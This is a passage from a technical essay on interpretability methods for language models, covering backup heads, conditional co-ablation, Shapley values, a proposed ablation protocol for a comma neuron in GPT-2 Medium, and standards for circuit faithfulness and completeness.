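Larger models have no documented list of backups, so Gong and colleagues tested eight of these models indirectly. In each model, they removed the four strongest induction heads and then ten more heads chosen by conditional co-ablation. Removing those ten did 1.9 to 22.5 times as much additional damage as removing ten random heads. The average across model families was 6.7, but corrected attribution patching averaged 6.9 without using the ablated model. Conditional co-ablation's clear advantage on the name task therefore doesn't extend to this test.

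They also tested, in twelve settings in GPT-2 Small, whether a head's growth predicts how much of the repair it accounts for. The correlation was positive in eleven settings, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

The researcher must supply the method's starting set, and nearly all the evidence comes from attention heads. Gong and colleagues divided GPT-2 Small's neurons into 96 groups and applied the method to the groups, but only to check that the code worked. The method's performance on individual neurons is unknown.

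The method is fast enough to be practical. It needs two runs per candidate plus a few shared ones, and took 39 seconds for the 384 heads of GPT-2 Medium with 48 prompts. At the same speed, testing all 98,304 neurons would take a little under three hours, whereas testing every pair of neurons would take nearly eight years.

### Other ways to test combinations

The simplest alternative is to remove a whole family of neurons, such as every neuron that responds to a preceding comma. This takes one run per prompt and detects redundancy within the family, however many members it involves. It can't identify which members matter, and it misses substitutes outside the family, such as a head that supplies the comma signal directly. Restoring one neuron at a time after removing the whole family helps identify the members that matter. In the three-route example, restoring any one route brings back the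 full output, whereas removing routes one at a time doesn't change the output until the last one is removed.

Shapley values give each component a single score by averaging its contribution over all orders in which a researcher could add the components to an empty model:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\right].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ components, and $v(C)$ is the output when only those in $C$ are present. With the saturating rule, whichever of the two routes is added first contributes 1 and the other 0, so each scores 0.5. Single ablation would give both a score of 0.

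But each route also scores 0.5 under the additive rule and when the output needs both routes. So a Shapley value can show that a component matters, but not whether it has a substitute.

Calculating Shapley values exactly again requires testing every subset of neurons. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) estimate the values by sampling, and take further samples only for neurons whose place among the most important is still uncertain. This made the estimate almost ten times faster. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) still uses the same shortcut.

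The freezing test from the previous section can also measure how much of the repair a single later component $u$ carries, by comparing the margin $m$ with and without freezing:

$$\text{repair}(u) = m(\text{remove } S) - m(\text{remove } S,\ \text{freeze } u).$$

A positive value means that the component's response to the removal helped. When Gong and colleagues froze the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation, the margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups. Freezing the heads whose output size tracked the name movers lowered it by 1.97. Freezing the documented backups thus didn't produce the largest loss, and these losses are not shares of a fixed total. Freezing also stops a component from passing on the effects of the ablation, so a component that normally relays the signal can give a negative value.

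An adversarial search looks for the combination of components whose removal does the most damage. Bushnaq and colleagues use one in parameter decomposition to check that a model can do without the pieces it supposedly doesn't need. An earlier version of the method sampled combinations at random. If any one of ten routes is enough and each has an even chance of removal, a random sample removes all ten only about once in 1,024 attempts, whereas an adversarial search looks for such cases directly.

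Likewise, a claim that none of the ten neurons in a fixed list matters should hold even for the combination whose removal does the most damage. Searching for that combination takes extra computation on every input, and the search can fail when every small step leaves the output unchanged. It may also find a combination that does damage only because it gives later layers inputs that never occur on real text.

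### Damage from large removals

Every test that removes many components has this problem, which is a form of the spoofing that Li and Janson describe. The resulting errors may have little to do with the function of the removed components.

The size of the disturbance depends on both the number of components removed and the directions of the changes. If 25 neurons each change the residual stream by one unit in the same direction, the total change is 25 units, but it is only about 5 if their directions are unrelated. Neurons with a shared function are more likely to write in similar directions, so removing a random group of the same size may disturb the residual stream too little to be a fair control.

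Ablating more components doesn't always do more damage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads of the name-task circuit lowered the margin by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads supported the right answer when the circuit was intact, and ablating them alone lowered the margin by 1.44. Once the circuit was ablated, however, they pushed the model toward the wrong name, so ablating them as well raised the margin by 1.08. A group of components may therefore have the opposite of its normal effect after a large ablation.

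Total damage is also a poor guide to whether a researcher has removed the right components. After Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and the documented backups, GPT-2 Small still chose the right name 71% of the time. When they instead removed the name movers and eight heads chosen by corrected attribution patching, accuracy dropped to 18%, but the changes in the margin were the least similar to those from removing the backups.

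One safeguard is to check whether the damage occurs only where the components should matter. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) does this for a set of directions that a model uses to count the characters in a line. Ablating them had a large effect only when the next token was a line break. The control was to ablate a random set of the same number of directions.

Another check is to make an equally large change where it shouldn't matter. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares replacing Gemma 3's activations at the position thought to hold the model's confidence with replacing them at the next position. Both replacements moved the residual stream about equally far from its original state, but the first restored 24.3% of the model's stated confidence and the second restored none. This comparison is more informative than checking only that the altered activations have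 a normal size, because distance from natural activations was a poor indicator of hidden pathways in Liu and Chen's tests.

Matched prompts also reduce the problem. With zero ablation, each additional component removed moves the model further from normal operation. The components that carry the previous token can instead be given their values from a prompt that differs only in that token. Replacing more of them then brings the current position closer to its state on the second prompt, which is a natural state. Replacing only some of them can still produce an unnatural mixture of the two states, so intermediate results need controls.

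### A proposed protocol for a comma neuron

The methods above suggest a way to test a comma neuron in layer 5 of GPT-2 Medium. This protocol is a proposal, and all its effect sizes are invented.

Start with several hundred pairs of prompts such as "On Monday, she left" and "On Monday when she left". Vary the word after the comma, and keep pairs for which the model predicts differently at that word. For each pair, choose one token that the comma makes more likely and one that it makes less likely, and let $m$ be the first token's logit minus the second's. The effect of removing a set $M$ is

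$$e(M) = \frac{m_{\text{comma}} - m_M}{m_{\text{comma}} - m_{\text{when}}},$$

where removal means replacing activations at "she" with those from the "when" prompt. An effect of 0 means that nothing changed, and 1 means that the margin is what it would be without the comma. Use half of the pairs to choose candidates and the other half to measure effects. Otherwise, the highest-ranked of 98,304 neurons will look important partly by luck.

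The candidates should include all neurons that pass the shifted-comma test, whether or not they are universal, and the attention heads that copy the comma. Each set needs at least 20 random controls from the same layers. Most random neurons change little between the two prompts, so their activations should be shifted until the residual stream moves as far as it does in the real test.

Then run the tests in this order:

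1. Replace the outputs of all attention heads at "she" in all 24 layers. The effect must be exactly 1, because the previous token has no other way to reach that position. Any other result means that the code is wrong.
2. Replace only the heads in layers 0 to 5. This measures how much the prediction depends on information that arrives before the comma neuron runs.
3. Replace the comma neuron alone. Also insert its comma activation into the "when" prompt to test whether its signal can influence the prediction.
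4. Repeat the replacement with one later layer frozen at a time. If freezing a layer makes the effect larger, that layer was offsetting the loss. If it makes the effect smaller, the layer normally passes the signal on.
5. Run conditional co-ablation with the comma neuron as the starting set, on the first half of the pairs. Repeat it with several unrelated neurons as the starting set. A candidate that ranks high every time is not a specific backup.
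6. On the second half, remove the best candidates by themselves and then with the comma neuron. Try the top 1, 5 and 20, and compare each result with the random controls.
7. Remove all the comma neurons together, then restore them one at a time.

Repeating steps 3 and 6 with fixed layer normalization factors would show how much of any interaction comes from rescaling. The same replacements on ordinary text, with each neuron set to its average value over tokens that don't follow a comma, should raise the loss mainly after commas.

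The table gives typical patterns for step 6.

| Neuron alone | Candidates alone | Together | Random control | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.04 | either the neuron or the candidates can support the prediction |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.04 | their contributions add up |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.04 | they form a chain, or the model needs both |
| 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.40 | the removal does general damage |
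| 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.04 | no sign that the prediction depends on them |

When the effects are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.45 and the control is low, step 4 helps distinguish a parallel route from self-repair. Freezing later layers should make the neuron's own effect much larger only if there is self-repair.

The pattern with no large effect is the hardest to interpret, because a substitute may lie outside the candidate set. Suppose that in step 2, replacing the heads in layers 0 to 5 has an effect of only 0.1. Later heads must then be able to bring in enough information about the comma by themselves, so removing early neurons could never have a large effect on the prediction. The researcher should replace those later heads too and repeat the test, or measure the activation of a component in layer 6 or 7 that reads the comma neuron's output.

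## Judging a claim about what a component does

Even if ablating a comma neuron changes nothing, the neuron may still respond to commas, and the model may still use its signal. Whether the result counts against a claim about the neuron depends on the claim. The table lists five claims that are easy to confuse, where X is a property of the text, such as a preceding comma.

| Claim | Evidence it requires | What ablating this component alone can show |
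|---|---|---|
| The component responds to X | Its activation changes when X changes and the rest of the text doesn't | Nothing |
| It carries information about X | Its activation predicts X across varied text | Nothing |
| The model uses that information | Changing the activation as a change in X would moves the output the same way | A specific effect supports the claim, but no effect leaves it open |
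| The model needs this component for it | Removing the component does more damage than removing controls | Either result is informative for the prompts tested |
| This component is enough for it | Restoring the component alone brings the behavior back | Nothing |

Ablation can't test the first two claims because they concern what happens before the component, and ablation changes what happens after it. Neither claim implies the other. The earlier "Angeles" neuron carries information about the previous token without responding to it. Conversely, suppose a neuron is active on the 5% of tokens that follow a comma and on another 20% for unrelated reasons. It responds to commas, but when it is active, there is only a 20% chance that the previous token was one.

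A researcher may be able to read information from a model's activations that has no effect on its output. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) makes this point about models that explain their own answers. A cue in the prompt can be easy to read from the activations because its tokens are in the context, so finding it there is not evidence that it influenced the explanation. Likewise, a classifier may find the comma at "she" because a head copied it there, even if no later component uses the copy.

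A single ablation tests whether the model needs a component, and the most common mistake is to treat it as a test of whether the model uses that component. The model can use a comma neuron's information without needing that neuron, if another route is enough by itself.

The usual test for sufficiency also doesn't fully match the claim. Barez and colleagues define a component as sufficient if the behavior occurs when only that component is active. The test they describe is denoising, which leaves the rest of the model running.

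Even a clear effect supports only a limited conclusion. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims by whether they concern correlations, the effects of interventions, or what would have happened on a particular input. If changing some activations changes how often a model refuses requests, they accept that this intervention affects refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will carry over to new kinds of prompts.

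They also consider claims about individual inputs largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for a simple ablation, since a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. It is harder to know whether the new activation represents a change only in X.

### The " an" neuron in GPT-2 Large

An informal investigation in 2023 is a good test of this scale. The researchers wanted to know how GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, predicts " an" rather than " a" before it has generated the word that determines which is correct. They found a prompt about picking an apple where the model gave " an" a probability of 64%. When they replaced "apple" with "lemon", the model predicted " a".

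They then ran the lemon prompt and inserted activations from the apple prompt. Inserting the whole MLP output of layer 31 closed 49% of the gap between the two prompts in the logit difference between " an" and " a". Inserting only neuron 892 of that layer closed 50%, so the rest of the layer added nothing overall.

The researchers also recorded the neuron's activation over about 10 million tokens of the Pile. The higher the activation, the more often " an" was the model's top prediction, and at the highest activations it always was. The neuron's output vector had a larger dot product with " an" than with any other token, and no other neuron's output vector had as large a dot product with " an".

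These results support some of the five claims better than others. The activation carries information about whether the model will predict " an", and the insertion shows that the model can use that information on this prompt. The neuron was partly sufficient, since its activation closed half of the gap. It is less clear what the neuron responds to in the text, because the researchers looked only briefly at its inputs. Its input weights also align with " an", so it may partly strengthen a prediction that earlier layers have already begun to make.

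"We Found An Neuron in GPT-2" calls the neuron crucial for predicting " an", which implies that the model needs it, but the paper doesn't report removing the neuron from the apple prompt. It acknowledges that several other neurons also promote " an" and that the model might rely on those on other prompts. It also says that the insertion showed the neuron's importance only for this particular prompt. A test of whether the model needs the neuron would replace its activation in the apple prompt with its value from the lemon prompt, first alone and then together with the other neurons that promote " an".

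Output weights would have been a poor substitute for these experiments. The researchers used the weights to pick out a neuron in layer 28 that seemed specific to " though", but its activation tracked that prediction much less cleanly, and the neuron also promotes " however".

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Researchers who describe a whole circuit make similar claims about a set of components. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) maps the circuit GPT-2 Small uses to name who receives something, and proposes three standards for judging such claims. Let $M$ be the full model, and let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference between the two names after replacing everything outside circuit $C$ with average values.

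- Faithfulness requires $|F(M) - F(C)|$ to be small, so that the circuit performs about as well as the model.
- Completeness requires $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ to be small for every set $K$ of the circuit's components, so that the circuit and the model still match after the same removal.
- Minimality requires that for every component $v$ in the circuit there is some set $K$ for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large, so that each component matters at least after some removal.

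The 26-head circuit in "Interpretability in the Wild" had a logit difference within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so it achieved 87% of the model's performance. Each head passed the minimality test, though for some the effect was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

The circuit's weak point was completeness. The circuit has too many subsets to test them all, so Wang and colleagues tried removing random sets and whole groups of similar heads, and found small gaps between the circuit's behavior and the model's. When they instead built up sets one component at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, which means the circuit and the model behave very differently after some removals.

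A simpler circuit shows why faithfulness isn't enough. It included the main name movers, the previous-token heads and several other groups, but left out the backups and the heads that work against the right answer. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's, so a researcher judging by faithfulness alone would have preferred it. But removing heads at random or in whole groups revealed its incompleteness much more easily than the full circuit's.

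Redundancy makes the standards conflict whenever a researcher looks for the smallest faithful circuit. If either of two routes, $a$ and $b$, is enough to perform the task, the smallest faithful circuit contains only one of them, say $a$. That circuit is incomplete, because removing $a$ disables the circuit but not the model, which still has $b$.

The minimality standard of Wang and colleagues avoids the conflict because the researcher can remove $a$ before testing $b$. This allows backups to count as part of the circuit, but it also makes the standard easier to meet, since a component can pass even if it matters only after an unusual removal. Reporting the set $K$ removed before testing each component lets readers distinguish such components from those that matter in the intact model.

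### What gate types add

Chen and colleagues describe the conflict more generally using their OR, AND and ADDER gates. They show that the smallest faithful circuit has every AND and ADDER connection but only one from each OR gate, while the smallest complete circuit has every OR and ADDER connection but only one from each AND gate.

The second result depends on a different definition of completeness. Chen and colleagues call a circuit complete if removing it destroys the model's performance. Removing one connection disables an AND gate, whereas disabling an OR gate requires removing all of its connections. Their proofs assume that each gate feeds directly into the output, which is rarely true of early components such as previous-token neurons.

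On three tasks in GPT-2 Small, Chen and colleagues compared circuits found by noising alone with circuits of the same size found by noising and denoising together. Removing the circuits found with the combined method did more damage, as expected if they contained more of the OR connections. But the two sets of circuits were about equally faithful, and the researchers acknowledge that this makes the practical advantage of the more complete circuits hard to demonstrate.

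Removing the whole circuit is a quick test, but it can miss a backup. In the earlier example, the output is $\min(1,\, a+b) \times c$. Suppose a researcher's circuit contains $a$ and $c$. Removing both reduces the model's output to 0, so the circuit looks complete. Removing only $a$ reveals the missing backup, because the model still reaches 1 through $b$ and $c$ while the circuit falls to 0. For a proposed circuit that includes a comma neuron, it is therefore more informative to remove only part of the circuit and keep everything else the prediction needs.

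### How the ablation changes the score

A faithfulness score also depends on how researchers remove everything outside the circuit. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) identified six choices researchers make when doing this, including the replacement value, the token positions, and whether to remove components or only the connections between them. They compared seven earlier papers and found that no two made all the same choices.

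They then retested the name-task circuit. The original score of 87% came from replacing components with average values at specific positions. Removing connections instead gave a median well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did. Replacing components with values from other prompts lowered the score, as did ablating at every position. The score also depended on the order in which a sentence introduced the two names.

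The score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 0.3. Averaging first gives $3.3/4.1$, or about 80%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 300%, which average to about 188%. On the real circuit, the second method also gave substantially higher scores. Scores varied widely between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent, so the average can be near 100% even when the circuit behaves unlike the model on many prompts.

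Some of this variation reflects a difference in what the circuit has to explain. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One connection supplies only position information. It belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but not when values are inserted from another text, which leaves the information intact because positions are the same in every text. An earlier study ran three search algorithms with inserted values but judged them against the zero-ablation circuit, and all three appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues matched the methods, all three found exactly the right circuit.

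The choice of prompts also defines the task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that one name-task circuit scored 0.07 on the two-person prompts used to find it, −0.41 on prompts with filler and −0.62 on prompts with three people. It scored poorly even on the two-person prompts, so part of the problem lies in the search method or the circuit's small size, as it kept only 5% of the connections.

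### Several explanations of one network

Fixing the prompts and the ablation still doesn't guarantee a single answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) trained a network small enough that they could check every possible circuit. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A".

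One study found 85 circuits that each reproduced a network's output perfectly. On average, about 536 ways of assigning logical functions to a circuit's neurons fitted their activations. The study also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where each could be running. It found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, even though a match required interventions on the algorithm and the network to have the same effects.

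The number of explanations rose from a median of 38 to about 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training on several tasks at once reduced the number, but selecting for simplicity still left more than one explanation.

Redundancy is only part of the reason. A completeness test could rule out circuits that omit a working substitute, but it wouldn't help choose among hundreds of interpretations of the same circuit. These networks are also far simpler than a language model. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why.

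A researcher who only wants to predict the intact model's output can use any faithful circuit, even when there are several. Having several matters when the researcher wants to know what will happen after removing a neuron, because equally faithful circuits can lead to opposite predictions about whether the behavior will persist.

### Whether better units remove redundancy

Some apparent redundancy may come from dividing the model into the wrong pieces. Many researchers therefore study features learned by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. If two comma neurons always act together, one feature might represent both, and ablating it would remove the whole signal.

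Neurons may be better units than this approach assumes. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are". They scored circuits by

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)},$$

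where $m$ is the average logit difference between the right and wrong verb forms, and $\emptyset$ means that the researcher has ablated every unit under study. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness.

About 200 neurons came close to both scores, doing about as well as similarly sized circuits of autoencoder features. Part of the improvement came from estimating each neuron's importance more accurately. Earlier comparisons had also used the MLP layer's combined output instead of its neurons' activations, which made the circuits about 100 times larger.

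The completeness score suggests that the neurons outside the circuit couldn't maintain agreement alone. But some of the 200 neurons in the circuit could still substitute for one another, because removing them all together doesn't test for this. The attention heads were also still running, so the result doesn't rule out redundancy among the heads that supply the neurons. The tests covered four simple sentence patterns, and previous-token neurons in GPT-2 could behave differently.

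Learned features can also create redundancy. An autoencoder may split one concept into several narrower features, or a specific feature may take over some of the cases that a general one should cover. The autoencoder also leaves an error, the part of the activations that its features fail to reproduce. If that error contains a copy of the comma signal, ablating the comma feature leaves the copy in place. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) cites an experiment in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. The choice of autoencoder can therefore affect which substitutes a researcher finds.

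Combining neurons into one feature is most likely to help when they are in the same layer and write the same signal. Ablating that feature still leaves the copy of the comma's information that a previous-token head wrote directly into the residual stream, and a second copy that a later head brings in. Larger units can include those routes too, but they explain less. The largest such unit would contain all the attention heads at "she". The comma's information couldn't arrive any other way, but we wouldn't learn how the model uses it.

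Choosing a better unit therefore removes some redundancy and moves the rest to another level. Researchers could measure how much redundancy is removed by ablating pairs of neurons and pairs of features on the same prompts. If the features have smaller positive interactions but carry as much of the comma's effect, switching to features has removed some of the neurons' redundancy.

### What to report

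Lin and Liu argue that a paper making a causal claim should state the assumptions behind it, test at least one, and explain what follows if they fail. They list three assumptions for activation patching: the chosen components account for all the relevant routes, the intervention does not activate a dormant parallel circuit, and the output measure reflects the property of interest. Backup heads violate the second assumption and often the first.

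None of the ten papers examined had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. The ten papers were chosen deliberately, so the counts don't estimate how common the omission is. In a second check of 30 papers, two people working mainly from the abstracts often disagreed about what counted as partial disclosure.

For a previous-token neuron, a useful report would state:

- the replacement value, the positions where it was used, and the neuron's activation before and after;
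- the prompts, how the researcher chose them, and the spread of results across them;
- the effect of removing the neuron alone, its candidate substitutes alone, and all of them together;
- the same measurements for control neurons, with equally large changes to the residual stream;
- the routes that the tests left out.

In one of the invented results for the comma neuron, removing the neuron and its candidate substitutes together took away 45% of the comma's effect on the prediction, though removing either alone had little effect. The researcher could then report that the model uses the comma information these neurons carry but doesn't need the comma neuron by itself. The other 55% must depend on routes outside the group, such as other neurons or heads that later components read directly, and the researcher should state which of those routes they have tested.
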